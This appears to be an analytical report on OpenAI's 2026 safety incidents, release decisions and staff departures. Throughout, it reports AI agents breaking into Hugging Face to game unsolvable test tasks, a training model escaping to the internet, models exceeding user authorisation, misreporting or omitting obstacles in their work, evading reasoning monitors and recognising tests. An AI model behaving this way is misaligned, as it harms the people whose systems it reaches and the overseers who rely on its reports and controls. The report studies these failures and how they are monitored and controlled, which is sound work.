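| Managers brushed such questions aside or acted too slowly | Two unnamed employees |

The emails are strong evidence that the two employees gave their warning before the attack. But the reporters did not publish the emails, and the article leaves out the dates, the recipients' names and the employees' jobs, so the two may not have been safety staff. The executives' reply matters most for the link to launches, but the evidence for it is weaker because it is unclear whether the reporters read it in the emails or heard about it from the workers.

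OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. He did not deny the exchange in the remarks the Times quoted. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Researchers at the security company Hacktron described a similar experience under their own names. In July, they told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on Slack that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Unnamed employees said that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. The article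 does not say whether Stuckey or Brockman received the two employees' emails.

Other staff had worried about security for years. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, dates the first internal concerns to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* describes what appears to be the same report, based on five sources, and says the warnings reached the board as well as management. These employees mainly feared theft, because anyone with access to OpenAI's source code could see technical details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI replied that it stored its most sensitive work separately, under strict access controls. This history makes the later warning more believable but doesn't confirm it, because guarding against theft requires different protections from guarding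 against a misbehaving model.

### The signs OpenAI had before the attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI *agents* (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to break in. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI described what its staff had noticed beforehand.

| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What happened next |
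|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July incident do not realise how significant this is |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of an internal service, and staff find that agents have taken control of it | OpenAI repairs the service and resumes the tests on 7 July |
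| 19 July | A third alert reveals more unusual activity | OpenAI starts to stop the tests, and the next day links its agents to the attack |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI had other warnings besides the two employees' emails. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

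### Whether closer monitoring would have prevented it

OpenAI's own findings support the employees' complaint. The company had long monitored its models' written reasoning, but had focused on models its staff used for coding, not on research such as training and tests. It estimated that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That might well have been enough warning, because in July staff began stopping the tests on the same day as the third alert.

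The estimate is probably too favourable, though. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company used findings from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor adjusted this way should be good at catching the same attack, but a version built in the spring, when nobody knew what to look for, might have missed it.

An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June the staff on call knew that agents were misusing an internal service and still let the test continue. By late August OpenAI had a stricter rule, under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The June alert was not false, so under this rule they should have paused the test. The rule might have mattered more than extra monitoring, but following it means interrupting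 tests, and executives in a hurry to release a model had reportedly been unwilling to slow testing down.

There is no public evidence that a release date influenced the advice on 27 June. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If the employees' emails concerned only models that OpenAI was preparing to launch, granting their request might have left the prototype without extra monitoring. But OpenAI's monitoring was weak across its research work, and a general improvement would have covered the prototype as well.

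Monitoring would not have removed the causes of the agents' behaviour either. They were looking for ways to pass the test without solving its tasks as intended, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating. Some tasks may also have been impossible. Before the attack, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. That makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

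(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Removing those tasks, or letting agents give up on them, might have prevented the attack even without a better monitor. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also gave its models the instructions and tools of its coding product during the same kind of test, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level.

Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, so OpenAI's executives alone cannot explain such incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety work, told the Times that the company seemed to have had "very bad security" and careless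 training, but that its competitors were not much better.

An outside investigation helps explain the agents' actions much more than the managers'. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They wrote that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But they examined events from 26 June to 13 July, so their investigation did not cover the signs in May or the employees' emails. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that a thorough independent inquiry would need interviews with staff. Interviews could also establish who read the emails and why nothing followed.

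The measures the employees wanted would probably have given OpenAI a better chance of stopping the agents before they reached Hugging Face. But they would have been far from a guarantee, especially if staff could still let a suspicious test continue.

### The pauses in August and September

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. On 18 August it announced a wider slowdown. It had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and was delaying its largest planned run. That run began on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

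The attack was only one reason for OpenAI's changes. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, such a model would have required stronger controls even without the attack. OpenAI also said that many of the alignment methods it was now applying more widely had been in development well before July. The attack probably sped up and broadened the changes, some of which were already under way.

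In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive at OpenAI, also reassigned a quarter of the engineers in his division to security infrastructure, according to a source cited by UA.News.

The September pause has a clearer cause. On 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access despite the new safeguards. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's "kill switch" had also failed. The company halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During that time OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

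This second incident tested the employees' idea, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring by then. The Insider reported that a monitor had detected the model's activity, which suggests that the investment was worthwhile. But the monitor did not prevent the escape, and a later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. Monitoring seems to have been better at limiting damage than at preventing escapes.

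OpenAI later said that its 11-day pause in work on its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The pause must have set the company back somewhat, though only OpenAI knows how much. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the claim alongside a proposal by Altman and Brockman for common safety standards, which would keep a company that takes more precautions from falling behind its competitors. Competition had reportedly been a problem in the spring too, when a release schedule left no time for a precaution that two employees had requested.

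### What OpenAI required by November

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that it should require structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for its most advanced models. It hoped these documents would eventually become *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use, but it still called safety cases "aspirational".

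Six weeks later they were a condition for some research. On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, described how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job and gets an identification number for it. If the job involves agents, it must be linked to an approved safety case.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
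3. If a monitoring system decides that the job should stop, it tells Control Room, which refuses all further requests.
4. The model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself breaks down, it blocks every job.

A central switch is useful because researchers keep changing the code for their own jobs, and a stop mechanism inside that code could easily break. It also addresses the failure TechSpot had reported in September. But even with Control Room, people or the monitors they build still have to decide which behaviour is serious enough to stop a job, as the on-call staff did on 27 June.

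On 18 November OpenAI published its fuller account of how it manages risk from training to release. The company requires safety cases throughout training and keeps its most advanced models off the live internet while they train. If monitoring detects a model on the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The isolation ends when a model enters internal use, because employees can then give it access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code. IT之家 reported that OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring from that point.

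By November, OpenAI had also accepted in its published policy that these measures would slow its releases. If the Times' account is right, this was a change from the spring, when executives refused more monitoring because it might delay a release. The attack and the September escape best explain the change, since the earlier emails had led to no known measures and OpenAI cited both incidents when it published the policy. The policy will be tested when a release date is close and a safety case is not ready.

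California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI then named four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards, partly to meet a commitment it had made in a White House agreement in September. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which should provide an independent check on whether the company has fixed the weakness the two employees described. California's suit could bring the two employees' emails and the executives' replies into the court record.

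## GPT-6.1 Astra: a release stopped in September 2026, and its successor

On 28 September 2026, during its pause in training, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model planned for October. It said the model had fallen short of its standards for safety and alignment. Fifty days later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported that this model was worse at telling users about obstacles it had met than the flagship already on sale.

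Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with the Wall Street Journal and in a statement to other news organisations. According to Reporter.gr's summary of the interview, *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών για την ασφάλεια*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help. But it was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways.

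### Exceeding permission and misreporting the work

GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, either by going ahead with a task without asking or by trying to use outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe. It was also more deceptive, because it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done.

Each failing makes the other more dangerous, because a user who is told about an unauthorised action has a chance to undo it. Suppose, hypothetically, that an older model exceeds its permission in 1% of tasks and conceals this in 20% of those cases. Over 100,000 tasks, it would conceal 200 unauthorised actions. A newer model with double both rates would conceal 800.

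Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra for the opposite qualities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quoted Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, as saying the company had taken "a lot of care" to teach the model to stay within what the user intended. OpenAI had also built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

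GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have done worse than GPT-6 Astra and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Jain's published remarks include no scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. The Journal did not say which two tests the model had done worse on, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

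GPT-6 Astra may also have behaved less well than OpenAI's tests suggested. On the day of the announcement, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives examples, such as inventing identities to deceive software developers and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

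### The trade-off with persistence

Jain said OpenAI has to balance "staying within scope" against avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

An agent might have to update a sales report when it can't open the company's database. If it is lazy, it stops. If it is persistent and respects its limits, it looks for the figures in files it is allowed to read, and asks for access if it can't find them. If it is persistent but ignores its limits, it finds a colleague's password and logs in.

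If training rewards an agent only for finishing the report, the agent that uses the password will do best. Training for persistence can therefore teach a model to exceed its authority, unless the training process checks how the model got the result. Jain described the trade-off but not its cause, so this is only one possible explanation.

The trade-off explains the misreporting less well. An agent can work hard and still report that it used somebody's password or failed to finish. If training rewards reports that sound successful, the agent may have an incentive to hide these things, but better checking could remove that incentive without making the agent work less hard.

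Developers can also improve both sides of the trade-off at once. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and also better at staying within its authority. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to study the causes of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems and use the model's base for further reinforcement learning, so the company kept much of the work that had gone into the release it gave up.

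### Who recommended the stop and who decided

OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The agency does not name anyone who recommended stopping the launch or made the decision, and Reporter.gr says only that the company decided. Jain probably advised on the launch, given Jain's job, but explaining the decision to reporters is not evidence that Jain recommended it.

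OpenAI's written rules don't settle the question either. The Preparedness Framework leaves launch decisions to the chief executive or a delegate, but it covers only a few severe dangers. A model that misreports its work to a user doesn't clearly fall under any of them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to require alignment tests that could block staff from using a new Astra model as a coding agent. GPT-6.1 Astra may have passed those tests and still not met the bar for models that OpenAI ships to users, which Jain called "extremely high".

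Even without names, the evidence is fairly good that the researchers' concerns could have changed the launch. They arose during internal testing, before the release, and somebody with the power to stop the launch must have heard about them. The plan then changed. The Associated Press called this a delay, but OpenAI set no new date for GPT-6.1 Astra, so the launch counts as stopped.

There is no sign of a dispute, however. The researchers may have had to argue for the decision, or executives may have readily accepted their results. OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to block launches over bad behaviour, which would have made the researchers' case easier to win.

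### Other explanations for the decision

The summer's incidents alone can't explain why OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra and released other models. They gave OpenAI a strong reason to be careful with a model that exceeded its authority, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face and one of its models had accessed an Australian health database. But OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra seven weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI also said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that escaped in training on 20 September.

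They probably made the test results count for more. In April 2025, OpenAI had launched a flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. By September 2026, the danger of an agent exceeding its authority was no longer hypothetical, and executives would have found it hard to defend a launch after their own staff had measured the fault.

Publicity better explains why OpenAI announced the decision than why it stopped the release. OpenAI could have dropped the model quietly, but it made the announcement the day before its developer conference and a White House meeting of AI executives, which its president, Greg Brockman, was due to attend. Altman had endorsed a call to slow down AI development earlier that month, and the cancelled release made his endorsement more believable.

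Still, the publicity also hurt OpenAI. Jackson points out that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that investors had begun to react badly to talk of unsafe AI. OpenAI had to admit that its newest model was more deceptive than the one on sale, which is poor advertising. Political pressure to appear cautious was mixed, since President Trump had called worries that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax".

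Stopping the release was less painful for OpenAI because it still had a cheaper new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to offer. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI launched it at the developer conference. The day before, a spokesperson had said that more models would be released soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. On one coding benchmark, GPT-6.2 Sol later scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If GPT-6.1 Sol was similarly close to GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI may have expected to lose few sales.

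That would explain why OpenAI could do without GPT-6.1 Astra, but not why it wanted to stop the release, since it normally sells an expensive flagship alongside cheaper models and did so again in November. GPT-6.1 Sol's results on authorisation and honest reporting would be better evidence of OpenAI's reasons. If Sol had the same faults as Astra, OpenAI applied its standard to only one of the two models, perhaps because the more capable one could do more damage.

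OpenAI might also have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because it was a bad product. A business that hands an agent several hours of work needs to know what the agent did, so a model that misreports its work is hard to sell. Safety and commercial interest both favored stopping the release, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each influenced the decision.

OpenAI released other models under the same scrutiny, so it would probably have launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October if the tests had gone well. The researchers' findings probably made the difference. What OpenAI had learned over the summer about the possible consequences of such behaviour probably also contributed, since the same test results might not have stopped the launch a year earlier.

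### Whether a company should make this decision alone

Jackson thought OpenAI deserved credit for making the right decision, but found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He argued that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally and had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He also argued that any company has a financial reason to release the best model on the market, and that competitors could take advantage of OpenAI's restraint. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

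David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, said that AI companies should manage the risks themselves and that the warnings were "becoming a panic", CBS News reported. Other opponents argue that restrictions could let China overtake the United States. An OpenAI spokesperson said that governments have an important role in setting strong safety standards, which should apply to the whole industry and not to one company.

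Few people would object to a company refusing to sell its own product. Jackson's argument matters more when a company decides that a doubtful model is good enough to release. A government veto would address that case while leaving companies free to hold models back.

How much it would help depends on whether the regulator notices different things. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company stops 80% of the launches that ought to be stopped, and a regulator would stop half of all such launches. If their mistakes are independent, the two together stop 90%:

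1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9

A regulator that relied on the company's own tests would tend to miss the same problems, so the gain could shrink to almost nothing. A second veto also blocks more safe models. If the company and the regulator each block 5% of safe models, again independently, together they block almost 10%.

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra suggests that a government tester can find things a developer's headline results do not show. OpenAI's test found no cases of the model going beyond its target, while AISI's simulations produced a range of unauthorised attacks. But AISI's report came out 25 days after the launch. Under Jackson's proposal, a government would assess the model while it could still prevent the release.

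### What OpenAI released in November

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Customers who would have received GPT-6.1 Astra in October got an improved flagship 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended to release it. On a test of multi-step professional work, OpenAI reported that the new flagship beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run.

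According to the system card for the new models, quoted by thezvi, both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those that test a model working as an agent, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was investigating why.

| | GPT-6.1 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
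|---|---|---|
| Staying within its authority | Worse | Similar on most alignment evaluations |
| Reporting its work | Less truthful about what it had and had not done | More likely to leave out known obstacles |
| OpenAI's decision | Launch stopped | Launched with stricter limits on cybersecurity help |

An agent can mislead a user as badly by leaving out an obstacle as by making a false claim. Suppose a user asks an agent to run ten software tests and one of them won't start. The agent could say "All ten passed", which is false, or "The tests I ran passed", which is true, but the user may release broken software either way. In September, Jain complained about how GPT-6.1 Astra "communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done", which could cover both answers.

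The main new limits OpenAI placed on GPT-6.2 Astra addressed a different danger, its use in cyberattacks. In an internal test using recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore made it refuse more of the riskier cybersecurity requests, and at launch planned to offer reduced refusals only to a small group of approved defenders. The company acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate security research. Early versions had also been worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules. OpenAI partly corrected this, but none of these changes makes the model report its work more fully.

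OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, which is more relevant to September's failings because a monitor can compare what an agent did with what it told the user. But in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had already been harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. thezvi had expected this but was still alarmed, and saw no sign that OpenAI had a plan to fix it.

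### Whether OpenAI applied the same standard

OpenAI may have applied the same standard to both models. GPT-6.1 Astra had two failings, while GPT-6.2 Astra apparently had one, which may also have been milder. OpenAI could reasonably release an agent that sometimes fails to mention a difficulty, but not one that acts without permission and then misreports what it did.

OpenAI may also have relaxed its standard. By November it had gone without its planned flagship update for weeks, and Anthropic had just announced Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra only days before Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Stopping a second flagship in two months would have hurt the company more than stopping the first, though none of this proves that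 it relaxed its standard.

The similar alignment scores are less reassuring than they appear, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Then:

measured failure rate = share of tests it does not recognise × failure rate in those tests

In an invented example, one model fails to recognise 50% of tests and misbehaves in 4% of those, for a measured rate of 2%. Another fails to recognise 25% and misbehaves in 8% of those, so its measured rate is also 2%, even though it misbehaves twice as often when it doesn't suspect a test. thezvi drew a similar conclusion from the card and argued that scores that stayed level meant OpenAI was losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

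OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's scores next to those of the two models it released. Suppose the figures below, again invented, were the share of reports in which each model misled the user about its work:

| Scenario | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| B | 4% | 6% | 7% |

In scenario A, a limit of 8% on misreporting would explain both decisions. In scenario B, no single limit could have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra and let GPT-6.2 Astra through. OpenAI would then need to show that GPT-6.1 Astra's authorisation problems were bad enough on their own to stop its release, so the comparison requires scores for both failings.

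All three models would have to take the same tests. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations on 22 September, six days before it announced it was stopping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so scores from before and after the update may not be comparable. The simulation of 54,000 coding tasks would be a good addition because it uses ordinary work, which a model may be less likely to recognise as a test.

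Outsiders would also need to know what limit OpenAI had set for each failing, and when. A limit written down before the tests would show that both models had faced the same rule, whereas executives could choose one afterwards to fit a decision they had already made. A breakdown of the omissions by severity would help too, because a user needs to be told about a missing backup more than about a slow website.

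## Resignations and dismissals of safety researchers, 2024 to 2026

Employees rarely criticise a launch in public while they still work for the company, so much of what outsiders hear comes from people who have left. Since 2024 several researchers have resigned from OpenAI or Anthropic and given safety as the reason, and OpenAI has dismissed others who worked on safety. None of them is publicly known to have left because they failed to stop a particular launch. Their departures are better evidence of how the two companies handle disagreement than of how concerns affect launches, and they may influence whether future testers raise concerns.

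### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI far more capable than people. Both resigned in the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which had undergone one week of final safety tests. On 17 May 2024, four days after the launch, Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024).

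Leike named no launch that he had tried to stop, though GPT-4o is the obvious candidate for one of the "shiny products" he mentioned. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about "the company's core priorities for quite some time", so the dispute probably began well before the GPT-4o tests, which a different team ran.

Leike's most specific complaint was that his team had been "struggling for compute". In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune later reported that the team never received that share. OpenAI closed the team the week Leike left, ten months into the four years, so it never had to show it had kept the promise. The shortage probably had little effect on GPT-4o, but it could affect later launches because researchers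 who can't run experiments take longer to develop the tests needed for launch reviews.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Brockman then published a longer post, signed by both men, in which they defended the company's record and said there was no proven playbook for developing much more advanced AI. In these replies, neither man explained what had happened to the computing power.

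Leike and Sutskever were part of a larger group. Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI, and by August Fortune (2024) had named eight more, including co-founder John Schulman. Not all of them left in protest. Some did not give safety as a reason, and OpenAI had reportedly fired two of the first eight over alleged leaks.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

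One of the eight, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He also refused to sign the company's exit agreement, which included a promise never to criticise OpenAI. Departing staff who didn't sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo's equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

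OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2019, but the public learned of them only after Kokotajlo described his to a Vox reporter. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI soon released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

The clause could have kept departing employees quiet even if OpenAI never enforced it, because they could not be sure that it wouldn't. The silence of former employees before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints. Some objections that OpenAI overruled in those years may have stayed secret because of the clause.

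In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI. The current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously. They wanted companies to:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
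- refrain from punishing people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Companies had the most reason to resist the last request, because it would let employees decide when the other routes for raising concerns had failed, and what they then published might include trade secrets. OpenAI and three of its safety researchers fell out over a similar question two years later.

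### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts on X, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon's account is weak evidence about launches, however. He had worked on pretraining, not safety, during his three years at the two companies, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what would happen as the race intensified, because under pressure "you have to cut corners".

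Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. It is therefore hard to argue that he exaggerated AI's power in order to raise the company's value, though his forecast could still be wrong.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. The two men held similar views of the danger but only Coxon resigned, so the decision to resign depends on whether someone thinks they can do more good by staying, as well as on how worried they are.

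David Robinson left OpenAI that autumn after three and a half years, during which he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He objected to the company's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge, and wanted protections closer to those in aviation and nuclear power.

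An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and OpenAI had done both that year. But Robinson was criticising how the company prepares the models it does release, which it could still rush even if it held others back.

Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes the essay at length. In those passages, Robinson criticises a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, but doesn't identify a launch he opposed. His testimony is good evidence that someone who saw 12 launches from the inside thought the process too hasty. It would be much stronger with one dated example of a warning OpenAI ignored.

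Robinson had expressed doubts before he left, too. The month before, he had posted that OpenAI was changing significantly by the day but that he did not know "whether we are changing fast enough", according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on alignment tests and Wang on safety cases. All three wanted companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable so that people could monitor them.

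The fullest account of the OpenAI dismissals is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information, a news site, reported on Astra's internal design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. It suspected three researchers of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the attack. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

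On 8 October the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies, including the board committee that can halt a release. They denied being the source of the article and said they had followed "the working norms of the time". In a statement the next day, reprinted by Financial Express, OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company also claimed to have found a significant breach of trust not mentioned in the letter, but did not describe the breach.

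| | Reason the researcher reports being given | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's later comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Contact with METR through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and the rules were still being written | Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups, and disappearing messages | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first | The same |
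| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and opened one sensitive email by mistake | It had no problem with the access itself |

Neither side disputes that the researchers talked to outside safety experts, partly on Signal, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. The two sides disagree about whether confidential information left the company, whether the rules forbade what the researchers did, and why OpenAI dismissed them. Balesni believes the dismissals were "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

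OpenAI had a legitimate reason to protect the design of its models. Anthropic agreed that month to give METR's staff access much like that of employees, but it also told its staff not to share model designs with METR. OpenAI had also tolerated open criticism for some time. thezvi quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

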